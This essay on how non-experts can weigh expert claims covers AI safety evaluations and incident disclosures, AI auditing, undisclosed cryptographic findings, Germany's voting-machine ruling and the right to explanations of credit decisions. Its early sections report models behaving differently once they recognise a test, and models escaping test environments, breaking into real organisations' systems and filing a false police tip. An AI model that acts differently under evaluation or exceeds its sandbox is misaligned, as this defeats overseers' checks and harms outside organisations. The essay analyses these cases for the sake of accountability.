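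*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, although the usual worry is that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test changed its results substantially, and the right and wrong purposes had opposite effects. A safety score therefore depends partly on what the model thinks the test is about.

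Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that they recognise a test. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, it found evidence that this recognition had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card barely estimates how this recognition changed the model's behaviour. Publishing such an estimate would help, but it wouldn't establish that the model has no hidden aims.

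### Incidents known only from the company

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that this disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. The company found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

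That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that it should have included. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. Outsiders can't repeat this second search, which relied on Claude to judge Claude models' conduct.

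On October 9 Anthropic disclosed more incidents, which it considered much less severe. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

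The police could confirm the incident from their own records, but only after the company had told them to look. Readers can't check most of the other cases, because Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and the police records support this for the Philadelphia tip. For the unnamed organisations, the public has only Anthropic's word, although the government agencies it notified could contradict it.

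The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor guide to how many it has had. Suppose one company has 10 incidents, finds eight and publishes all eight. Another has 40, finds four and publishes two. The second company looks safer, although it had four times as many incidents.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice who can't judge a subject herself could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about it. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use.

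1. **The experts' arguments.** A novice often can't tell whether an expert's evidence is true, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other ignores them. This is some evidence that the first knows more. A quick, smooth delivery is weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses have it too.
2. **Agreement from other experts.** She can find out how many other specialists take each side.
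3. **Appraisals by other experts.** These include degrees, professional licences and other credentials.
4. **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.
5. **Track record.** She can check whether an expert's earlier claims turned out to be right.

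The gap in the drug studies is a good reason to ask who paid for a study, though it doesn't prove that anyone lied, since companies may sponsor research on the drugs they expect to do well. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect. If everyone in the field exaggerates results to attract funding, a novice who consults more of them will hear the same exaggeration.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people can calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't. Novices can then also place some trust in the people she trains or recommends.

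Many claims about AI safety don't produce a record like this. Someone who predicts that a model won't cause a catastrophe this year will probably be right even if she knows nothing about the model, because catastrophes are rare. A prediction that a model will fail a particular kind of test is more useful, if somebody publishes the result.

### When agreement adds weight

Several experts who agree may provide no more evidence than one. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, hearing the same opinion from a follower adds no further evidence.

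Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. An expert endorses such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false. If she endorses this one, the chance that it is true rises to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A second expert then endorses it too. The new odds are

4 × *a*/*b*

where *a* is the chance that the second expert would agree with the first if the claim were true, and *b* is the chance that he would agree if it were false.

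| How the second expert decides | *a* | *b* | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats the first expert | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Checks half the time, otherwise repeats | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Always checks independently | 80% | 20% | 94% |

The second expert adds weight only if *a* is larger than *b*, which means he would sometimes have caught the first expert's mistake. For Goldman, an expert can also add weight by starting from a colleague's reasons, looking for objections she missed and finding that those objections fail.

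A small independent group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose two independent experts endorse the claim, while a third rejects it along with 100 followers who always repeat him. The odds are 4 × 4 × ¼, or 4 to 1 in favour, even though a novice counting heads would find 101 against and two in favour.

### Can novices apply these tests?

In 2011 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed criteria for judging scientists that she thought anyone with a secondary education and web access could apply. The first is expertise, which ranges from people with no training in the subject to its leading researchers. The second is honesty. Conflicts of interest, past fraud, selective quotation and misrepresenting opponents count against a scientist. The third, epistemic responsibility, means answering to others who know the subject. Scientists fail it if they avoid peer review, refuse to share data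 or keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it. Once novices know whom to trust, they can find out whether those people agree.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* presents the objection that such methods won't reliably lead novices to better justified judgments. Each test requires some of the knowledge the novice lacks. She may not be able to tell a refutation from a confident change of subject, or a respected journal from one that publishes anything for a fee. Someone who already distrusts a field can also find a conflict of interest for almost anyone in that field. *Living with Ignorance* adds that all the experts may have interests that differ from the public's, and suggests that this may be the usual situation.

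The objection applies more strongly to using the tests to pick a winner than to using them to find reasons for caution. A novice who can't tell which of two cryptographers is right can still discover that both work for the company whose product they are praising. She should then be less confident, even if she doesn't know what to believe instead. Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

### A secret discovery about encryption

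On December 2, 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But one of them, the National Security Agency, separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

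Three days later, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) points out that neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards or said whether the discoveries weaken or completely break them.

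Goldman's first test is no use here, because the companies published no argument to assess. Anthropic had been far more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that such an attack is very easy to verify. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtler result from July, on the widely used cipher AES, was harder to check and needed experts.

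The July results give Anthropic a short public track record in this field. The agencies have strong credentials, but the NSA's record is mixed. In 2014 the US standards body withdrew its recommendation of a random number generator after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened it.

The organizations involved have competing interests. In September Axios reported that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a striking discovery could impress investors. But too much alarm could lead to restrictions, and the joint statement argues against slowing legitimate research. The NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has its own reasons to keep a weakness secret.

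### How many independent judgments does the public have?

Several organisations have vouched for the discovery, but some of them learned of it from the others.

| Who | Public position | How they know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Found weaknesses | Its own research |
| OpenAI | Found weaknesses | Its own research |
| The NSA and two other US agencies | The discoveries affect cryptography in use | The companies told the government |
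| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The discovery is new and valid | Its US partner told it |
| The British prime minister's office | Agrees with the NSA | Not stated |

Two separate discoveries would be strong evidence, but the public has only the companies' word that they were separate. It is also unclear from the statement whether both companies found the same weakness. If they found different ones, neither discovery confirms the other.

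The NSA may well have checked the mathematics, which would add a third judgment. It is less clear whether the British centre's approval counts as another. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre learned of the discovery through classified channels and referred questions about who had made it to the NSA. The centre's approval adds weight if its staff reworked the mathematics themselves, but almost none if they accepted the NSA's conclusion. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office agreed, but the office probably relied on the government's own experts.

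So if the companies' account is accurate, the public has between two and four independent judgments that a weakness exists. It has fewer independent judgments that the danger is not immediate. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the government and the companies as coordinating to calm fears about encryption. People who agree on a message in advance may each believe it, but outsiders can't treat their statements as separate evidence.

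The organisations' actions provide a little more evidence. Both companies brought the switch of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive if nothing is wrong. Britain kept its target of moving its highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Both decisions fit a real weakness that ordinary criminals can't yet use, but they would also fit other explanations, such as a general expectation that AI will soon find more weaknesses.

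The companies could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their unpublished papers without revealing their methods now. If they released the papers in 2030, anyone could confirm that the text hadn't changed since 2026. If they had completely broken an algorithm, they could also invite outsiders to send public keys and return the matching secret keys. That would prove the claim immediately, but it would reveal which algorithm was broken, and it wouldn't work for a discovery that only makes an attack somewhat faster.

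### A proposal for outside auditors

Secrecy leaves the public dependent on people with access, so it matters who gets access and who pays them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors regularly examine the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Most outside assessments now use only public information and products. When a company grants deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

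Under the proposal, auditors would inspect the models' internals, training processes, use of computing power and records of how the company makes decisions. They could also interview staff. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors would assess the risks of model theft, misuse, unintended behaviour and wider social harms, including risks from models the company uses only internally.

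The proposal grades audits by how much the auditors still have to take on trust.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company, mostly about particular systems | The best current practice |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a wider look at the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
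| 3 | Fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor who depends on a company for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would standardise audit contracts so that companies couldn't shop for a favourable one, require a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry, and make auditors disclose financial ties. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A separate body, like the one the United States created for accountants after the Enron scandal, would supervise auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

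In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment from Gujarat, India, that suggests such rules can work. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment mattered. Measuring pollution is also much simpler than assessing an AI company.

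### Government testers and present law

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, avoids one of these problems because taxpayers fund it. It can also publish findings that a company hasn't announced. The institute, rather than Anthropic, first reported an incident during its tests of Claude Mythos 5. But it needs companies' cooperation to test models before release, and it mainly examines models rather than whole companies. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country also has its own interests. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly because governments may lack the staff and speed to do all the work.

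The law requires less than the proposal does. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models evaluate them and report serious incidents. It also lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A voluntary code under the Act calls for outside evaluators, with some exceptions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law defines such incidents too narrowly to cover the Philadelphia tip.

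### Better evidence or false comfort?

The case for auditors is strongest where outsiders lack only access. An auditor could search a company's logs instead of relying on transcripts the company chose, try to break into its systems with permission, and see the results of dangerous tests. Even preparing records for outside review can help, as it did with Anthropic's fourth break-in.

The interests test also applies to the auditors' supporters. Contributors to the proposal include people from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems and so could gain work from it. Outsiders can judge many of their arguments for themselves and needn't reject them because of this interest, but it does give outsiders a reason to want evidence from people who wouldn't benefit.

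A lenient audit can be worse than none if people treat it like a strict one. Suppose auditors examine 100 companies, 10 of which have a serious hidden problem, and never raise a false alarm. Strict auditors catch eight of the 10, so two of the 92 companies that pass have a problem, or about 2%. Lenient auditors catch only two, so eight of the 98 that pass have a problem, or about 8%. That is only slightly below the 10% before any audit, yet companies in both groups can advertise that they passed.

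Publishing each audit's level would help readers tell audits apart. An expiry date would also help, because a company may change its model within weeks of an audit. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

Neither remedy helps with hidden aims. An auditor with complete access would have to use the same unreliable tests as the developer, and Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. Several auditors who used the same test would share its mistakes, so their agreement would add little evidence, even if each had worked honestly and independently.

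## When is the approval of experts not enough?

Even when experts are honest and competent, their approval may not be enough. Germany's highest court reached this conclusion about voting machines in 2009, without finding that the experts who approved them had made a mistake.

### The German voting-machine judgment

In Germany's 2005 federal election, about two million people in five states voted on machines from the Dutch company Nedap. Voters pressed keys on a panel that looked like a ballot paper, and the machine stored each vote only on a removable memory module. At the end of the day, it counted the stored votes and could print the totals. A federal technical institute had tested sample machines, and the interior ministry had approved the machines for use. The ministry refused to release the test reports, citing Nedap's trade secrets.

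Two citizens challenged the election. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2009) ruled that using the voting machines had violated the principle that elections are public, which it derived from the constitution's commitments to democracy, the republic and the rule of law. Under this principle, citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

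Voters could not check for themselves that the Nedap machines had recorded their votes correctly. The display showed a voter that the machine had registered her vote, but not what it had stored. Poll workers could compare the number of votes with the number of voters, but those numbers would still match if the machine had moved 100 votes from one party to another. A recount would only have read the same memory again. The court also noted that large-scale fraud with paper ballots takes a lot of effort and is likely to be discovered, while one altered program can affect every machine that runs it.

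Official testing could not make up for this. Only specialists can evaluate a test report or a program's source code, so publishing them would not have let ordinary citizens check anything. Testing also takes place long before election day, so it can't show what happened to the votes. Seals, secure storage and criminal penalties for fraud were not enough either.

The court did not ban voting machines. It said a machine could print a paper record for the voter to check before casting her vote, and officials could keep the paper for a recount. Voters could also mark paper ballots that a scanner counts. This standard concerns what citizens can check, regardless of how many do. In the Michigan mock election, few unprompted voters reported the errors on such a printout.

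The court allowed exceptions to protect other constitutional interests. Nobody can watch a postal voter fill in her ballot at home, but postal voting lets more people take part, which the constitution also protects. The court found no comparable reason to allow machines without a paper record. Such machines might prevent spoiled ballots and counting mistakes, but so could machines with a paper record. The court also rejected speed as a justification, since hand counts already produced a preliminary result within hours. It still let the 2005 result stand.

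### Would a cryptographic proof meet the standard?

Benaloh and colleagues would accept checks that only specialists can do, as long as voters can choose the specialists. They acknowledge that much of the checking in their systems requires calculations nobody can do unaided, but one checker who finds a confirmed error is enough to overturn the count. Voters would still be delegating these checks to others. The German court expressly left open whether techniques other than paper could satisfy the constitution.

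The argument against such a proof, based on the court's wording, is that a voter who can't follow it has to ask someone with special expert knowledge, just as she would if officials had published the source code. She could confirm by hand an error that someone else had found, but she couldn't confirm that the count has no errors.

A proof does avoid one of the court's objections to official testing, because it concerns the votes people actually cast, not a sample machine that experts examined months earlier. Voters also rely on other people when officials count paper ballots. Someone in Munich can't watch the count in Hamburg, and Benaloh and colleagues point out that a paper audit may convince only those who watched it or trust someone who did.

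Almost any adult can watch a count of paper ballots and report what happened, but few people can evaluate a cryptographic proof. A voter who distrusts one cryptographer can ask another, but both may miss the same errors. Under the court's wording, a system that relied on a proof alone would probably fail. Designers can avoid the dispute by combining encrypted votes with a paper record, as Wombat and STAR-Vote do.

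### The 2023 social insurance elections

Germany has since tried verifiable online voting in less important elections. In 2023, five health insurers let 22 million members vote online instead of by post for the boards that represent them. KPMG's *Evaluierung des Modellprojekts zur Durchführung von Online-Wahlen bei den Krankenkassen* (2024), the official evaluation, reports that members cast about 334,000 votes online, 6.7% of the total.

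In *German Social Elections in 2023*, Hilt, Kulyk and Volkamer (2023) had a lay person, a security expert and a voting expert try the largest insurer's voting system. After voting, a member had 30 minutes to check her stored vote by scanning a code with a second device. The lay person skipped this check because it was tedious and the instructions didn't explain its purpose. The lay person was still inclined to trust the system, mainly because it seemed too complicated to assess. The constitutional court had wanted trust to rest on an opportunity to check.

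There are reasons to apply a lower standard to these elections. Bagnato, Müller-Török and colleagues (2025), in *Evoting at the German Social Elections*, note that the boards mostly advise and supervise, that political parties don't stand, and that the results rarely end up in court. Members had also voted only by post for decades, so online voting had no polling stations to replace. A security firm that reviewed the online voting system found that its requirements were based on the level of protection postal voting offers.

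But the law that governs these elections also requires them to be open to public checking. The federal commissioner for the elections considered the online vote compatible with that principle. An independent expert he hired recalculated the result and confirmed how many seats each list had won. But the expert also found that the system couldn't distinguish an invalid vote from one corrupted by a software fault or an attack. KPMG adds that the insurers couldn't check some of the security requirements themselves and relied on assurances from their contractors.

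Bagnato and colleagues conclude that the system was not auditable. The election server, not the voter, signed each stored vote, so they argue that dishonest administrators could have added votes on a large scale. Helios had a similar weakness at Louvain. In that case the individual check would not have helped, because a member who never voted had no code to scan.

The legal basis for online voting covered only the 2023 elections. The insurers' association, vdek, has been lobbying for a permanent legal basis in time for 2029, according to its register entry *Gesetzliche Verstetigung der Online-Wahl bei den Sozialwahlen* (2024).

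### What must a person refused credit be told?

Just as a voter wants to know whether officials counted her vote correctly, someone refused credit by an automated system wants to know why. In a case from Austria, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what such an applicant is entitled to learn.

A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the agency told her nothing more, so she went back to court to have the ruling enforced.

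The Vienna court handling that case asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed the woman's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert said that, to let her check that this information was accurate, the agency should also list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The court worried that companies could otherwise give false explanations, and asked the CJEU whether people must be able to determine that a decision was really based on the reasons they received.

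The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand because its main purpose is to let them give their own view of the decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. For a credit score, it might be enough to tell the applicant how far different data would have changed the result. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that applicants should be able to understand which of their data the system used and how it used them.

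The right applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A credit agency can't avoid this obligation by pointing out that the phone company made the final decision. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the CJEU ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as such a decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

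The judges did not expressly give people a right to check that an explanation is true. The words "actually applied" mean a false explanation would break the law, but they don't help anyone detect one. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court may be able to check the explanation, but the person would then have to rely on its word.

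### What an explanation lets someone check

Suppose a phone company refuses Nora a contract and explains that applicants need 60 points.

| Factor | Nora's data | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,100 | 30 |
| Late payments in two years | 2 | 5 |
| Time at current address | 1 year | 15 |
| **Total** | | **50** |

The company adds that Nora would have received 15 points for one late payment and 25 for none. She checks the data and finds that one of the late payments belongs to another woman with the same name. Without it she has 60 points, enough for the contract. She can also object to the rule, for example by arguing that a recent move is weak evidence of whether she pays her bills. A complicated formula would have made both objections harder to find.

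But Nora can't tell from her own case whether the company used this rule. Suppose the company secretly refuses everyone from the north of the city and accepts everyone else. Her refusal fits both rules, and she would need to know about other applicants to tell which one the company used.

| Applicant | Points | Part of the city | Result under the stated rule | Result under the secret rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
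| Nora | 50 | North | Refused | Refused |
| Omar | 75 | North | Accepted | Refused |
| Pia | 45 | South | Refused | Accepted |

If Omar was refused or Pia accepted, the explanation was false. This is why the Vienna expert wanted a list of scores as well as the formula. Without such a list, Nora could still test the explanation by having the wrong payment removed and applying again. If the company still refused her at 60 points, it would need to explain why. If it accepted her, she could rule out a ban on the north of the city, but not every other secret rule.

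An expert with the formula and other applicants' records could test whether the company had applied its stated rule, but Nora couldn't use them herself. She can use the plain explanation to contest the decision, but it gives an expert much less to test. The company could provide all three, sending the other applicants' records only to a court or regulator to protect their privacy. It could also use a protocol like Kroll's to prove that its announced rule had produced Nora's score, but she would then need a specialist to check the proof. Benaloh and colleagues accept that kind of reliance on specialists in elections, though the German court might not.

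### Why people trust aircraft and medicines

People fly in aircraft they can't inspect and take medicines they can't analyse. They rely on the experts who tested these products and the regulators who approved them, and this is usually reasonable. If the law allowed only aircraft that passengers could check themselves, hardly any would fly, and those few might not be safer. A critic of the German judgment could therefore ask why voting machines should need more than a competent regulator's approval.

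One reason expert approval is not enough for elections is that an election has to produce a legitimate government as well as an accurate count. An aircraft passenger needs the aircraft to be safe, whether or not anyone proves it to her, but voters whose side lost need a reason to accept the result, and a correct count that they can't check gives them little. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court observed that public checks make it possible to refute unjustified suspicions as well as to correct manipulation. Relying on official approval is also circular. Voters can remove a government that regulates aircraft badly, but only if the election works, and the minister whose department approves the voting machines usually belongs to a party competing in it.

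Airlines and manufacturers also have strong reasons to prevent a crash, which would be a disaster for them, whereas someone who rigs an election may gain power from it. Even for ordinary products, certification is less reliable when the maker profits from a hidden fault. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars had passed those tests, but measurements on the road helped to expose their higher emissions in normal driving.

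Finally, some errors stay hidden unless people can check for them. Everyone learns of an air crash, and investigators look for the cause, but a miscount may produce a result that looks normal. Medicines fall in between, because a patient who doesn't recover can't tell whether the drug failed, but researchers can compare thousands of patients who took it with others who didn't. Nobody can make such a comparison for a secret ballot after the election. If a voting machine without a paper record changed the votes before storing them, there is no record of what voters chose.

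Experts can find many hidden errors later, so a hidden error alone does not justify demanding checks that lay people can carry out. The case for such checks is strongest when nobody could find the error later, someone would gain from it, and the result needs the consent of people who distrust those in charge. Elections meet all three conditions. Translation programs and spam filters usually meet none, so a good independent audit may be enough for them.

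Decisions by public authorities resemble elections more than most products do. An authority saves money when it wrongly refuses someone welfare, and the applicant can't go to a competing authority. An applicant who doesn't know the rule may also never suspect a mistake. A lender that wrongly refuses a good customer loses business, and the customer can try elsewhere, although other lenders may buy the same credit score. Both applicants need an explanation they can understand, but the welfare applicant has a stronger claim to evidence that the authority actually applied the rule it stated. But a welfare application, unlike a vote, doesn't have to be anonymous, so a court can reopen the file and correct the decision.

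Requiring rules that lay people can follow may make decisions less accurate. Suppose a complex model refuses 500 eligible applicants and a simple points system refuses 600. If nobody can successfully challenge the model's decisions, the points system leaves fewer people without the money they are owed as long as more than 100 of the 600 get their refusals overturned. It is uncertain whether that many would succeed, because many people who noticed an altered vote in the online experiments blamed themselves and said nothing. Applicants also can't overturn a refusal that follows the rule exactly, even if the rule is a poor guide to who needs help.
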